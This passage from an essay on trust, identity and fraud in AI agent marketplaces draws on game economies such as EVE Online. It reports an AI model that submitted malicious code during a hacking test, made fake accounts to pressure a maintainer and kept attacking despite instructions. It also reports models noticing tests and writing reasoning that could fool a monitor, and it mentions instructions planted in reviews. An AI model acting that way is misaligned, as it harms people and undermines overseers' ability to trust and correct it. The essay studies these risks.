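Even without selling an agent, its owner might replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, or change its instructions, and keep all its ratings. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that older reputation systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address such changes. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and the blockchain identity accountable for the agent. They have built a prototype to measure how much computing the checks require, but have not yet tested the whole system.

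*AICID* (2026) proposes public records to identify AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record lists the underlying model, its version and the human operator. A marketplace could use similar records to show separate ratings for each version.

An owner could lie about the version, though, and verifying an agent's code does not identify the model if the code queries one on someone else's servers. Resetting ratings after every update would also punish owners who fix faults. Giving recent ratings more weight would be less precise but would work even when nobody announces a change. If the person or company behind the agent has been verified, customers at least know who is responsible for the replacement.

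### Objections to binding

Binding an agent to a principal requires someone to collect information about that principal. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. If an agent's identifier appears in many activity logs, attackers could also learn from a leak which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit. Personhood credentials and intermediaries reduce this risk, but an intermediary that holds everyone's names is also a target. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

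Identity checks can also shut out small traders, much as Linden Lab's charter rule shut out small honest banks. A $5 check would cost about seven times what the median agent with traceable income on Base had received. Marketplaces could require only a personhood credential for small sales, and a full identity check once a seller's income or the money it holds passes a threshold. The threshold has to apply to all of a principal's agents together, or a large seller could stay below it by dividing its business among hundreds of agents.

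Criminals can steal credentials or pay people to use theirs. Short expiry times and revocation limit the damage from theft if the owner notices it. Renting is harder to stop because the owner cooperates, and someone who rented out their identity for $20 may have no money to repay the victims. Privacy protections that prevent sites from linking a person's activities also prevent them from noticing that one credential is suddenly in use on many sites. Still, cheats must pay for each new identity they rent, and people willing to rent one out are scarcer than free accounts.

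A company can serve the same purpose as a rented identity. In many places, someone can cheaply register a company, sell under its verified name, and abandon it when customers complain. Registries could check who owns the company, but the owners can use nominees in their place. A deposit, or an insurer that agrees to cover the company's debts, gives victims something to claim against even if the company has no assets. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurers might take on some of the responsibility for what agents do.

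Knowing a seller's name is also of limited use when the seller is in a country whose courts won't help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that no central authority governs agents on the open internet and lists standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps. A marketplace can exclude a foreign seller without going to court, and buyers can deal through a marketplace in their own country that accepts liability for its sellers. Both give the marketplace more power over who may trade.

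None of this shows a buyer whether the data is right. A verified company can sell a stale share count, and a signed delegation proves only that the seller's agent had permission to make the sale. Certificates of quality could help, but only if the certifier checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

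## How far evidence from games applies to AI agents

Anyone who applies evidence from EVE Online and Second Life to AI agents assumes that players behave much like people elsewhere, and that agents behave much like people. Social scientists have debated the first assumption for about twenty years. The evidence on the second is much newer, and agents are quite unlike players in several ways.

### Whether game economies behave like real ones

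In 2009 Edward Castronova, Dmitri Williams and colleagues published the first study to calculate national statistics, such as inflation and gross domestic product, for an online game. Sony gave them records of 314 million transactions in EverQuest II, a fantasy game. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* reports that the economy behaved as economists would expect, but with much larger swings. On one server, which runs its own copy of the game world, prices rose by more than 50% in five months because money flowed in and the population changed.

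Williams suggested that virtual economies might closely resemble frontier, developing or black-market economies. Open markets for AI agents are also new and lightly policed, so they may resemble these economies too. But the study measured prices and output, not how often traders kept their word.

Economists generally expect prices to rise when the money supply grows, but a longer study of a different game gave a less clear result. Rempel (2020), in *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*, pointed out that the EverQuest II study covered only about four months and did not calculate how closely prices followed money. In 97 months of EVE data, a 1% increase in the money supply was associated with a 0.19% fall in prices. After a game expansion in November 2016, it was associated with a rise of about 0.39%.

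According to Rempel, CCP kept adding more efficient ways to make things, which pushed prices down until the 2016 expansion let people play for free and brought in new buyers. He also compared trade in 64 of EVE's regions. A region's security level helped predict how open it was to trade, but its distance from the main trading hub did not once he accounted for security. This comparison is more relevant to trust than the explanation of prices, although it concerns piracy more than broken promises.

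Castronova would probably not be troubled by the odd price results, because he attributes strange behaviour in virtual worlds to the rules of each world. He was later involved in an experiment on a football management game that started some players with more virtual currency than others. In *An Experiment with 575,000 Subjects*, he calls it his fourth major study of the subject and says that none had found virtual societies acting differently from real ones. If he is right about the effect of rules, a game is a good guide only to markets with similar rules, such as free new names and irreversible payments.

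Vili Lehdonvirta, who studies virtual economies, objects that the term "virtual world" misleads researchers, because once they have compared a game to a country or a planet, they design their studies around the comparison. Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, thinks it can be too optimistic to assume that games map directly onto life outside, though less often than one might expect. He also thinks researchers should be able to explain where the match fails and allow for it. With AI agents, this means asking whether each difference from games makes cheating easier or harder than it was for players.

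### Cheating for sport

Some EVE players cheat because they enjoy it, and some will pay to hurt a rival. *Intelligent Trading Agents for Massively Multi-player Game Economies* (Reeder, Sukthankar and colleagues) describes wealthy players who wage economic "war" by selling at a loss so that nobody else in a market can make a profit. A program told to earn money has no reason to do this. Victims may also take bigger risks with game money than they would with their savings. Some Phaser investors, for example, suspected a pyramid scheme but invested anyway, hoping to get out early.

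On both counts, EVE probably had more fraud than a market of profit-seeking agents would. But a thief in EVE could not legitimately sell the proceeds, whereas digital dollars are worth the same to a thief as to anyone else. That should attract professional criminals, who will put more work into an attack than a bored player would. Nobody has measured these opposing effects, so even a reliable estimate of EVE's fraud rate would not tell us the rate among agents.

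The methods of fraud seen in games apply to AI agents better than the rates of fraud do. Repaying a small trial sum before stealing a large one works on any buyer who judges by past payments, whatever the thief's motive. Safeguards that worked in EVE also deserve some confidence, since courier firms there rarely failed to deliver even though other players destroy cargo for fun. But a cargo worth 1 billion ISK cost only tens of dollars to replace, so those firms never had to withstand thieves who were after serious money.

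### Speed and copies

James 315 needed two months to build a history for his character. At his estimated success rate of one in twenty, he had to contact about a thousand people to find his fifty-odd investors. A program could write to a thousand people in minutes. Building a history would still take two months, but the program's owner could do it for a thousand identities at the same time, each with its own modest record of honest sales.

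This weakens any test that relies on traders having limited time. The thief who befriended the directors of Vanguard Frontiers spent six months on one corporation, while copies of an agent could befriend the directors of hundreds. It also raises the stake needed to deter theft. The $462 stake that would deter the trader with $1,000 of client funds rises to about $998 if she has an equally good name in reserve and can resume work the next day. But if each name requires its own stake, a thousand names still require a thousand times as much money.

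Copies are also harder to recognise. James suspected that the tellers at the EVE Intergalactic Bank were all one person because they made the same spelling mistakes. Agents that belong to different, honest people may also write alike if they run on the same model, and a swindler can tell each copy to write differently.

Speed also helps buyers. Reeder and colleagues argued that a program constantly monitoring the market could react to sudden changes faster than most human traders. However, speed does not help buyers judge the quality of the goods.

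### When many buyers share one model

Suppose a false offer has a 5% chance of fooling each of 1,000 buyers. If the buyers are people who decide independently, about 50 of them lose money. Now suppose they all use agents with the same model and instructions, so the offer fools either all of the agents or none. There is then a 5% chance that all 1,000 buyers lose money and a 95% chance that none do.

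The average loss is the same in both cases only if the swindler has to guess which offers will work. He can usually avoid guessing by buying access to the same model and testing offers in private. If he tries 50 offers, each with an independent 5% chance of working, he has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that works. A swindler in EVE had to practise on real players, who could warn others.

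Real agents are less uniform than this, because their principals give them different instructions and the same model can respond differently to the same situation. Sharing a model also makes weaknesses easier to fix, because a developer can protect every agent that uses the new version. Players had to learn about the margin trading scam one at a time, and it kept working for years after others had published instructions for it.

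Ratings are also less reliable when reviewers share a model. If a hundred verified buyers all use a model that classifies a jacket as waterproof because the listing says so, their hundred good ratings provide little more evidence than one would. Checking that each reviewer is a different person does not fix this. A rating system would also need data on which models the reviewers used.

The games have no close equivalent to instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads. An agent might mistake these for orders from its user, whereas a player who is persuaded by an advertisement won't mistake it for an order from their boss. The instructions could even be in reviews that the agent reads to protect itself, since anyone can write a review, including the seller. Newer models mostly resist such tricks, but evidence from games still understates the danger.

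### Honesty that comes from training

Theories of reputation assume that a trader cheats when cheating is profitable. People are often more honest than that, like the students who shipped about a third of their orders when they had nothing to gain by it. Training could likewise make an AI agent more honest than its incentives require, or make it cheat even when it gains nothing.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing its hacking ability. It also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated similar situations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared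 with 0.3% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and none for its newer Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

The fake accounts amounted to a small Sybil attack that nobody had asked for. Mythos 5 had no customers to win or money to make. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably acted out of a tendency to complete whatever task it had. A bad rating may not deter an agent like that, but it still gives the agent's principal a reason to choose a different model.

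The low rates also offer limited reassurance. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from noticing the test.

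### Replaying an agent's decision

Researchers can return an AI agent to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run the agent again. They can't do this with Bad Bobby, so they can't find out whether he would have robbed the Titans 4 U investors if his trustees had kept the new shares from him.

Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the model's next actions, so nothing reached the internet. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

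When the researchers asked the model separately, it generally said that such an attack would harm a real person. Interviewing an agent is therefore a poor way to vet it. In TruthMarketTwin, by contrast, the GPT-4o sellers cheated less than their interviews suggested.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many real programmers use such assistants. A monitor that reads this reasoning may accept the excuse, and Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

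Even so, this is far more than EVE's recruiters had, since they could read an applicant's payments and messages but could not put the applicant through the same situation again. This advantage belongs mainly to principals and developers, because someone buying an eight-cent data sheet cannot see the seller's logs or replay its decisions. A marketplace could run the tests for its buyers if it can also make sure that the seller doesn't switch models afterwards.

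### EVE Online as a place to test agents

Researchers have also tried to put programs into EVE's economy. In 2008 Reeder and colleagues made hourly records of the buy and sell orders at one of the game's trading hubs for four weeks. They focused on the materials for Tech 2 goods and inferred the trades by comparing each record with the next. Their program learned from three weeks of data when to place an order and at what price, and they tested it on the fourth.

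The program beat every fixed strategy the researchers compared it with. When buying platinum technite, for example, it paid about 2.7% above the estimated market price, while the best fixed strategy paid 5.3% above. But real traders would have reacted to the program's orders, and the simulated market did not. The researchers hoped that regular retraining would help such programs resist players who tried to exploit them, and left trading against live players for future work. EVE's software also handled each exchange, so the program never had to decide whom to trust.

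A much larger project began in 2026. CCP Games is now called Fenris Creations, and Google has bought a minority stake in it, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the deal. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) lists what Google DeepMind wants to study in the company's games: learning continuously, remembering over long periods, planning months ahead, and dealing with many others who may cooperate, compete or negotiate. The agents will start in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from players, then move to EVE Frontier, where DeepMind plans to study how people and agents live alongside each other. DeepMind will consider the live EVE Online only once the agents' abilities are mature.

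So far the partnership has produced a help system that uses Google's Gemini models to answer new players' questions. Moufarek and Bolton report no results on how agents trade in EVE, and their stated aims do not include studying fraud or trust. The offline copy would suit a study of both well. Researchers could give some agents permanent names and let others change theirs freely, switch escrow on and off, and count every honest venture along with every theft. Nobody made such a count for EVE's human investors.

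Researchers who test AI agents in games would have to interpret the results with care. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated hacking runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and an agent that treats a situation as fake may cheat more than it would with a client's money. Models' training data probably also includes accounts of EVE's famous swindles. An agent that turns down an ISK doubling offer may only be repeating advice from a guide for new players, and could still fall for a fraud nobody has written about.
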